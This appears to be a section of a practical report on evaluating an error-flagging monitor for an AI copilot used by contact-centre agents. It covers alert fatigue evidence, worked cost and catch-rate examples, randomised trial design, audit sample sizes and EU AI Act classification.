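Conklin and colleagues cite research in which between 85% and 99.4% of clinical alarms in hospitals were invalid, and other studies in which staff exposed to false alarms responded more slowly to real events. According to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, some hospital staff who had experienced fatigue disabled or avoided alarms. Customer service agents might likewise turn off a monitor or work outside the copilot, if they are able to.

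In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon combined results from 20 studies and estimated that an unreliable aid becomes worse than none when its reliability falls below about 70%. This threshold is a poor minimum standard for a monitor if reliability means the share of all suggestions classified correctly, because even a monitor that never flags anything would pass with 97%. The strict monitor also scores 97% and the loose one 85%, so both pass too.

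The 70% figure is also a poor minimum for precision. Even the strict monitor's precision is only 48%, but it can be worth having if agents can check each flag quickly and errors have serious consequences. How much false alarms matter also depends on whether people can check them. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four laboratory experiments on this. When at most half of the alarms were true and participants couldn't check them, most participants ignored a substantial number. Access to information that could confirm or refute an alarm greatly reduced this effect, although a heavy workload changed the result. This is another reason to put the policy line inside the flag.

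### How far the response can fall

On a day with 300 wrong suggestions, the strict one of the two invented monitors flags 180 and the loose one flags 270. If agents using the strict monitor catch 60% of the 180 flagged errors and 20% of the 120 unflagged ones, they catch 108 and 24, for a total of 132.

If the extra false alarms reduce the catch rate for flagged errors to 30%, agents with the loose monitor catch 81 flagged errors and 6 unflagged ones, or 87 in total. The loose monitor flags 90 more errors than the strict one, but agents catch 45 fewer. They still catch more than the 60 they would with no monitor, but they are interrupted 1,725 times a day.

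The loose monitor draws level with the strict one if agents catch *f* of its flagged errors, where

270*f* + 6 = 132

This gives *f* = 0.467, or about 47%. The earlier break-even point was higher, at about 49%, because it also accounted for interruptions and wrongful rejections.

The UCLA study allows a rough check of whether a fall from 60% to below 47% is realistic. Over 90 days, or about 64 working days, an agent would see about 120 flags from the strict monitor or 550 from the loose one. By the number of alerts alone, agents with the strict monitor resemble the quarter of UCLA doctors who received the fewest alerts, and agents with the loose monitor resemble the third quarter. Murad and colleagues estimated that the odds of responding were 29% lower in the third quarter than in the first. The same reduction would lower a 60% catch rate to 52%. An agent would reach the highest quarter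 at about 11 flags a day, where the same calculation gives 36%.

| Flagged errors caught with the loose monitor | Total errors caught, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| 60%, no decline | 168 |
| 52%, as in UCLA's third quarter | 145 |
| 47%, level with the strict monitor | 132 |
| 36%, as in UCLA's highest quarter | 104 |
| 30%, the invented example | 87 |

On this evidence, nine flags a day might not be enough to make the loose monitor worse. But UCLA's reminders didn't interrupt doctors, and nobody recorded how many were false. The loose monitor's flags are wrong 84% of the time, so agents may well learn to ignore them sooner.

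Ancker and colleagues mention a more pessimistic possibility, probability matching, in which people respond to an alarm about as often as it tends to be right. If agents did this exactly and caught every error they checked, they would catch 48% of the errors flagged by the strict monitor and 16% of those flagged by the loose one. In total, they would catch about 111 errors with the strict monitor and 48 with the loose one, which would make the loose monitor worse than no monitor.

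The gap would narrow slightly if agents relied more on the monitor and checked unflagged suggestions less carefully. If they caught only 10% of unflagged errors with either monitor, they would catch 12 fewer errors with the strict monitor and 3 fewer with the loose one, and the break-even point would fall to about 43%. The choice would still depend mostly on how agents respond to flags.

### Which remedies have good evidence

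Raising the threshold is the most obvious remedy, and it also makes the remaining flags more accurate. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after staff retired irrelevant drug alerts. Some of this modest drop may not reflect greater attention, since removing the alerts that people override most lowers the average rate by itself. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* found that overrides remained common even after changes that greatly reduced the number of alerts. A company should therefore raise the threshold only if agents then catch more errors in total, since the monitor will flag fewer of them.

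Severity tiers avoid some of that loss. In the earlier example, which used the loose threshold only for the top tenth of suggestions, agents saw about 2.5 flags a day. If they still catch 60% of flagged errors, they stop about 17 of the 30 errors in that tier. They would stop 13 with the strict threshold everywhere, and 9 with the loose one everywhere if they then caught only 30% of flagged errors. Evidence that tiers work in practice is limited. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes them as feasible, but only in single-site studies.

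The same review mentions software that learns which alerts each clinician tends to override and suppresses them. Doing this in a copilot monitor is risky unless someone has audited the flags. In the outpatient study above, software trained on overrides would have learned to hide the drug interaction warnings, although nearly nine in ten overrides of those warnings were inappropriate.

The evidence for merging repeated flags is stronger. After the clinicians in New York had overridden a drug warning once, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient. If an agent has confirmed that a manager extended a customer's refund period, the monitor shouldn't raise the same flag each time the copilot rephrases its answer. It should raise a new one if the amount or the order changes. Another customer who asks about refunds needs a separate flag, because her purchase date will be different.

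Merging alerts too broadly can hide important information. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that monitored health data for outbreaks and reporting errors. Its first system produced tens of thousands of alerts a day, and the reviewers abandoned it. Grouping the alerts masked important data, partly because nobody knew in advance which grouping would be useful. The team then ranked unusual data points instead of setting a threshold, and reports that reviewers worked 54 times as efficiently. Reviewers could start at the top of the list and stop when the items became uninteresting. Agents see suggestions one at a time, so a ranked list would suit a supervisor who reviews flags after the conversation better than an agent during it.

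Vance and colleagues found that varying a warning's appearance helps with habituation, but it doesn't help with false flags or a lack of time. Agents will also take longer to read a flag if they have to work out what a new box means. It is probably better to keep the flag in the same place and change its wording to describe each problem, such as "Refund limit: 30 days since Monday" or "This delivery date belongs to another order". A company could try random changes of colour later if it finds signs of habituation in its logs.

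Fixing the source of the errors is the remedy with the clearest benefit, although no experiment here tests it. Suppose the old refund article produces 60 wrong suggestions a day. If the strict monitor performs as usual, it flags 36 of them. Agents catch about 26 of the 60, and the other 34 reach customers. Correcting the article would prevent all 60 errors and remove the 36 flags.

The monitor's precision would fall from 48% to about 42%, as it would with other improvements to the copilot. The company should also fix the causes of false flags. Adding any missing managers' exceptions to the customer record would remove flags that agents were right to dismiss. Someone should group the flags by cause every week and send the largest groups to whoever maintains the article, the policy table or the record.

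### Signs of fatigue in the logs

A high dismissal rate does not by itself show alert fatigue. Agents who judged every flag perfectly would still dismiss 52% of the strict monitor's flags and 84% of the loose monitor's, because those flags fall on correct suggestions. An increase in the rate could mean that agents are fatigued, that the monitor has become less accurate or that the copilot now makes fewer mistakes.

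The response rate can also fall or rise because the software changes how often it shows an alert. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes a redesign after which an alert appeared 4.92 times per patient instead of 1.12. Clinicians clicked its link 0.67 times per patient both before and after, so the response rate per alert fell from about 60% to 14%, a drop that could be mistaken for severe fatigue.

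Dismissals of true flags are much more informative. Auditors can find them by checking a random sample of flags. They should also record whether the agent opened the source or corrected the answer, since an agent may dismiss the flag and still fix the mistake.

How long an agent takes to dismiss a flag can help explain what went wrong. Reading a specific flag takes perhaps four or five seconds, so an agent who dismisses it in less than a second almost certainly hasn't read it. That may be reasonable if the agent checked the same purchase date a minute earlier, but fast dismissals of true flags that the agent hasn't seen before are a concern. If agents spend several seconds on true flags and still dismiss them, the wording may be unclear or the evidence unconvincing.

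The third sign is a decline over weeks. Ray and colleagues found that only one of 22 systematic reviews gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts. They propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. They acknowledge that this definition is untested, but it is better than an override rate because it counts only the responses that should have happened.

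A contact centre needs a fairly large sample to detect such a decline. If auditors read 200 of the strict monitor's flags each week, about 96 will be true. At a catch rate of 60%, a comparison of two weeks has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a fall to 50% could easily be chance. Comparing two four-week periods would reduce the margin to about seven points. At UCLA, the decline took months, so a two-week check would probably have missed it.

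Once the decline is clear, managers can look at where it occurs. If agents miss more true flags only when they have several chats open, the company should reduce their load before it redesigns the flag. If the decline is limited to refund flags, most of which have been false, the company should revise the rule that triggers them. If agents returning from a two-week holiday respond well to every type of flag for a few days and then start missing more again, habituation is a more likely cause, although they may have improved just because they were rested.

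## Testing a monitor in a working contact centre

A company can learn a lot about a monitor before any agent sees a flag, but it needs a randomised trial to show whether flags stop errors from reaching customers. The cheaper tests should come first, because they can reveal problems that would waste a trial.

| Test | What it can establish | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Replay on past conversations | Which known errors the monitor would have flagged | Whether it copes with live data |
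| Silent running | How many flags there would be, how fast and how accurate | How agents respond to them |
| Simulated calls with planted errors | Whether agents understand a flag and can act on it | How often they do so on an ordinary shift |
| Randomised trial | What flags change in live work | Whether the effect lasts beyond the trial |
| Continued auditing | Whether results are getting better or worse | Why, unless some agents still work without flags |

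### Before agents see live flags

Replay runs the monitor on old conversations whose suggestions reviewers have already labelled. The main risk is giving the monitor information it wouldn't have had at the time. If a new refund limit took effect on Monday but wasn't entered in the policy table until Thursday, a replay of Wednesday's call has to use the table as it stood on Wednesday. The monitor should then miss a suggestion that breaks the new limit, as it would have done live.

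In silent running, the monitor scores live suggestions but agents see no flags. This shows whether purchase dates arrive in time, whether the checks slow down at busy hours, and whether a few agents would get most of the flags. The average could be two flags a day even if a refunds team gets eight. Silent running also provides the pass-through rate without flags, which is needed for the trial.

This leaves the company with warnings that nobody acted on. It should keep this stage short and have someone review the most serious cases the same day, so that it can call customers back before they act on a wrong answer.

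In simulated calls, trainers play customers and the company plants errors in the AI's suggestions. Agents can then practise on rare but serious mistakes, such as a payment to the wrong account, and the company can compare several flag designs. The company should leave some planted errors unflagged and flag some correct suggestions. Agents who can't resolve a flag in a quiet training room are unlikely to resolve one on a live call.

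The catch rate in these calls will probably be higher than in normal work, because agents know that someone is watching and errors have to be much more common than usual to make the exercise practical. At a 3% base rate, an agent would see only one or two errors in 50 suggestions.

The company shouldn't plant errors in real customers' conversations. If agents relay 80% of wrong suggestions, most errors planted without a flag would reach customers who never agreed to take part in a test. A later apology may not help a customer who has already bought a replacement. Deliberately causing a false statement would also be harder to defend than Air Canada's mistake. And the company has little need to plant errors, because the copilot in the running example already produces 300 real ones a day.

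### Why the trial should randomise agents

The trial should assign some agents to see flags and others to work without them, while the monitor scores everyone's suggestions. Showing or hiding the flag at random for each risky suggestion would give more data from fewer agents, but what agents learned from the flags they saw would affect how they handled suggestions whose flags were hidden.

Suppose an agent sees a flag about the new refund limit at 10 a.m. and the monitor hides a similar one at 11. The agent may catch the second error because of the first flag, in which case the trial would underestimate how useful flags are. If the agent instead takes the missing flag as a sign that the suggestion is safe, the trial would overestimate it. Agents would also see only half the usual number of flags, so the trial would understate alert fatigue.

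Wang and Baiocchi calculated the size of this last problem in three simple models, in which people come to over-rely on an algorithm, tire of it, or learn when to trust it. Their formulas imply that a long trial showing the algorithm's advice on a random half of decisions captures only half of the effect of repeated exposure.

Randomising individual decisions still has an advantage in their simulations. The estimate is biased but less noisy, and with few participants the noise can matter more than the bias. In the alert fatigue model, their own design, which randomises people, was more accurate only when fatigue was strongest and the trial had more than about 5,800 participants. In the over-reliance model, the number of participants above which their design was more accurate ranged from about 175 to 3,700.

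Randomising agents still seems right for testing a monitor. These models assume that exposure to the algorithm doesn't change how people decide without it, so they leave out the spillover in the refund example. The company also needs to know whether agents tire of the flags, which is hard to learn from the other design.

Agents can influence each other too. Someone who sees the refund flag may tell a colleague in the other group about the new limit, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites or clusters when this is likely. A contact centre with dozens of separate teams could randomise by team, but one with six large teams would have too few for a reliable comparison.

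Some protections should apply to both groups. If the company blocks payments to unverified accounts, it should do so in both and test only the flags. Corrections to the knowledge base should also reach both groups at the same time. If the company uses the flags to find outdated articles, correcting them will then prevent errors in both groups. The trial won't count that benefit, so it may understate the monitor's value.

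### What to measure

The primary outcome should be the pass-through rate in a random audit of all suggestions, flagged or not. Auditing only flagged suggestions would miss the errors the monitor didn't detect and any decline in how carefully agents check unflagged ones. Auditors shouldn't know which group an agent is in. The analysis should keep agents in the group the company assigned them to, even if they ignore the flags or stop using the copilot.

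The other outcomes are wrongful rejections, handling time, repeat contacts and workload. Repeat contacts are a weak measure of errors, as the Alibaba results showed, but a sharp rise would be a warning. Each repeat contact should count towards the group of the agent who took the first contact, since the customer may reach someone in the other group the next time.

Workload is harder to measure. The usual method is a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, which asks people to rate the demands of a task. Agents can complete one at the end of a shift, but their answers won't show which flag caused trouble, and filling one in after every flag would add to their workload.

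Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Proactivity*, estimated cognitive load from the transcripts of 34 finance professionals who each spent up to 10 hours valuing a fictional tyre company with help from GPT-4o. They distinguished intrinsic load, which comes from the difficulty of the task, from extraneous load, which comes from poorly organised or badly timed information. They estimated extraneous load by comparing the model's replies with the step the person was working on.

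An increase of one standard deviation in extraneous load went with quality scores about half a point lower on a scale from 0 to 5, roughly three times the drop for intrinsic load. The most damaging feature seemed to be task switching, where the model brought up a step the person hadn't asked about. Less experienced people's work suffered more. But Lepine and colleagues didn't assign anyone to a high or low load, so people who were already struggling may have had messier conversations.

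A contact centre can't reuse this measure directly. It relied on over 8,500 hand-labelled passages and a breakdown of the valuation into 101 graded steps, which 87 finance professionals reviewed. The model's replies also averaged 404 words, far longer than a flag should be.

Tracking switches is still useful. Suppose an agent is confirming an address when a refund flag appears. The company can use the logs to check whether the agent goes back to the address, how long that takes and whether the customer has to ask again. It should track these things for the rest of the conversation, because people who wrote disorganised messages tended to keep doing so in later turns. It could then compare the results with end-of-shift questionnaires from a random sample of agents.

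### How many suggestions to audit

Earlier examples assumed that agents catch 20% of errors without a flag and 60% with one. The strict monitor flags 60% of errors, so its flags would reduce the pass-through rate from 80% to 56%. A standard formula gives the number of wrong suggestions needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this, using a two-sided test at the 5% level:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

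With *p*₁ = 0.80 and *p*₂ = 0.56, the answer is about 56. This treats every suggestion as independent, but careful agents will catch more errors than careless ones. The intraclass correlation measures how similar the results are within each agent. If it is 0.1 and the audit finds ten wrong suggestions per agent, the sample has to be 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large. This multiplier is called the design effect.

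| Fall in the pass-through rate | Wrong suggestions per group, if independent | After the design effect | Suggestions to audit per group, if 3% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 56% | 56 | About 105 | About 3,500 |
| 80% to 72% | 444 | About 840 | About 28,000 |

The second row is what we'd expect if agents caught only a third of flagged errors. At two minutes per suggestion, auditing both groups would take about 230 hours for the larger effect and almost 1,900 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, for the smaller one.

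Spreading the audit across more agents helps. At ten errors per agent, 105 errors would come from only about 11 agents in each group, who might happen to be unusual. With 100 agents per group and an average of less than one audited error each, the design effect almost disappears, and about 2,000 suggestions per group would be enough to detect the larger effect.

Auditing more suggestions can't make up for having too few agents. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, even thousands of suggestions from one agent give no more information than ten independent ones would. A centre with fewer than about 45 agents per group therefore couldn't reliably detect the smaller effect, however much it audited. The correlation of 0.1 is assumed, and the company should replace it with an estimate from silent running.

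Before paying for the larger audit, the company should check whether the smaller effect would cover the monitor's costs. In the running example, the strict monitor's interruptions and wrongful rejections cost about $76 a day. Suppose software, upkeep of the policy table and auditing cost another $500 a day, and the average error that reaches a customer costs $15. The monitor then has to prevent about 38 of the 300 daily errors to pay for itself. That is a fall of about 13 percentage points, so a fall of eight points wouldn't be enough.

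The smallest trial can't show whether the monitor meets that threshold. If it found a fall of 24 points, the margin of error would be about 17 points, so the true fall could be from 7 to 41. To have an 80% chance of showing that a true 24-point fall is more than 13 points, the company would need to audit about 11,000 suggestions in each group of 100 agents. That would take around 730 hours of reading in total, which a large centre could justify if it expects to use the monitor for years.

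### Designing for repeated exposure

Agents may respond well to flags in the first week and badly in the twelfth, or the reverse. Most trials are too short to show this. In the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, the median participant made 28 decisions, whereas an agent in the running example sees 50 suggestions in a day.

The company needs some agents who first see flags in week 12, when they face the same suggestions as everyone else. A simple comparison over time doesn't solve the problem, because by then the copilot may have started to make errors that are harder to spot.

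Suppose that, in week 12, agents who have never seen flags relay 80% of wrong suggestions, agents who are new to flags relay 56%, and agents who have seen them from the start relay 68%. Flags reduce the rate by 24 percentage points at first, but by only 12 after repeated exposure. A trial that ended after a week would have shown twice the benefit the company is getting by week 12.

Wang and Baiocchi also recommend a fourth group, whose flags stop partway through. If these agents then relay only 75% of errors, they have learned something that lasts after the flags stop. If they relay 85%, they may have come to depend on the monitor and be worse off without it than agents who never had it.

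The full design, which they call a stepped double wedge, staggers the starts and stops over many periods. Their formula for dividing up the participants also works for a trial with just two periods. For 200 agents and a change after six weeks, it gives these groups:

| Group | Agents | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flagged | 62 | No flags | No flags |
| Always flagged | 51 | Flags | Flags |
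| Late start | 51 | No flags | Flags |
| Early stop | 36 | Flags | No flags |

This design answers the main question less precisely, because the second-half comparison between agents who always see flags and agents who never do uses 113 agents instead of 200. Detecting the 12-point loss from repeated exposure using the overall pass-through rate would also take at least 15,000 audited suggestions in each of the two groups compared.

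Auditing only flagged suggestions can reveal that loss with a far smaller sample. In this example, the overall rate rises to 68% because agents catch 40% of flagged errors instead of 60%. About half of the strict monitor's flags fall on real errors, so fewer than 250 audited flags per group should be enough to detect the difference. The general audit is still needed to check whether agents have become careless about unflagged suggestions.

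The comparison should use the late starters' first week or two with flags, before they get used to them. The company should also avoid changing the copilot or the monitor during the trial. If a change is unavoidable, every group should get it on the same day. Even 12 weeks may be too short, because the decline at UCLA took many months.

If the benefit shrinks as agents see more flags, the company can't tell why from the numbers alone. Agents may be ignoring the flags or following them without thinking, so the company should interview some of them before deciding whether to raise the flagging threshold or retrain people. If the flags do harm at first and help later, the more obvious remedy is to have agents practise on simulated calls before launch.

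### Incentives and flag logs

Where managers judge agents on handling time, every check counts against the agent, though the average increase is small. For someone who handles 50 chats a day, two flags at 12 seconds each add about half a second per chat. But asking a manager about an exception might take four minutes, all in one conversation, and an agent who is close to missing a target has a good reason not to ask.

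The company can remove this penalty by excluding time spent on flags from agents' personal scores, up to a limit so that nobody leaves a flag open to gain time. It should exclude this time from the first day of the trial, but still use the full handling time to judge the monitor.

Punishing agents for ignoring flags creates a different problem. If dismissing a flag can lead to a warning from a manager, agents are safest obeying every flag, or opening the source and clicking "checked" without reading it. Agents who obeyed all of the strict monitor's flags would catch all 180 flagged errors but also reject 194 correct suggestions a day, ten times as many as in the earlier example. Their pass-through rate would look excellent, which is one reason to measure wrongful rejections as well.

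Feedback based on logs can still help, as the coaching at Penda suggests. But Penda's measure also rewarded clinicians for clearing alerts even when the alerts were wrong. A contact centre could instead privately show each agent a few audited cases where they followed a wrong suggestion or rejected a correct one.

Privacy may also affect how EU law classifies the monitor. Annex III of the AI Act lists AI systems as high-risk if employers intend to use them to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat either monitoring or evaluation as enough, even if it has no effect on pay or working time.

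But the draft makes an exception that fits a copilot monitor well. A system that supports workers in their tasks, without pressing them to be more productive, should not count as high-risk if it flags possible problems only to the worker. The European Commission gives the example of software that stops information from going to the wrong recipient. Software that compares a worker's sales results with the company average and shows the results only to that worker should not count as high-risk either.

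A monitor could lose this exception if supervisors receive a list of agents who dismissed flags. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out that a system that profiles workers, for example by scoring their reliability, also can't use the Act's separate exemption for lower-risk systems. It is less clear whether a monitor would keep the first exception if it blocked refunds until a manager approved them, because the manager would learn about a problem in an agent's case even if the purpose was to check the refund.

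The trial needs records of how each agent responded, so it raises the same question. Auditors can replace names with codes, and the company can bar managers from using the data in appraisals. These steps would support the argument that the trial evaluates the monitor rather than the agents. However, the draft doesn't settle the point, so a company in the EU should take legal advice before starting the trial.

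The European Union's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for Annex III systems, including those used in employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The guidelines may also change before then. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

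The Act's ban on AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace is already in force, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The company therefore shouldn't measure workload by using software to detect stress in agents' voices or faces. Heart-rate sensors are also a poor choice because, under the Commission's draft, systems that measure physical signs such as heart rate or fatigue may be high-risk when employers use them to assess performance. Questionnaires and counts of interrupted steps avoid most of these problems, provided the company doesn't use the results in appraisals.

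### Deciding whether to keep the monitor

The company should write down what would make it keep, change or remove the monitor before anyone sees the results. By the end of a trial, people will have spent months on the project, and it will be tempting to find some measure that improved. For the running example, the rules might look like this:

| Fall in the pass-through rate over the last four weeks | Decision |
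|---|---|
| The whole 95% interval is above 13 points, and the monitor stays within the limits on harm | Keep it |
| The whole interval is above 13 points, but the monitor breaks a limit | Change it and run a new trial |
| The interval includes 13 points | Extend the trial once, by six weeks, then remove the monitor if the result is still unclear |
| The whole interval is below 13 points | Remove it, or redesign it and start again with silent running |

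The limits on harm could be a 0.5-percentage-point rise in the share of correct suggestions that agents reject, a 2% rise in handling time, and no clear rise in the pass-through rate for unflagged errors. Using the last four weeks matters because an early benefit may fade. In the example where repeated exposure halved the effect, the monitor would have met the 13-point threshold in its first week but not by the end.

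Someone outside the project should review serious incidents during the trial and have the power to stop it if flags cause harm. Nobody should check the primary outcome repeatedly and end the trial when it looks good, because random variation will eventually produce a good week.

If the company keeps the monitor, auditing has to continue, since any change to the copilot or to company policy can outdate the trial's result. A new copilot model should go through replay and silent running before agents see flags on its suggestions. The company would also benefit from leaving about 20 of the 200 agents without flags and choosing a different 20 at random every three months. This provides a current comparison group, and each rotation shows what happens when agents lose their flags and when they get them back. Twenty agents are too few for a precise answer each quarter, but the results will accumulate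 over a year or two.

A monitor can also stop being worthwhile if the copilot improves. If only 1% of suggestions are wrong, the strict monitor's flags would still lower the pass-through rate by 24 points, but would prevent only 24 errors a day. At $15 per error, that saves $360 a day, while the monitor costs about $565 a day to run. The company should then remove it, or keep it only for suggestions where an error costs far more than $15.
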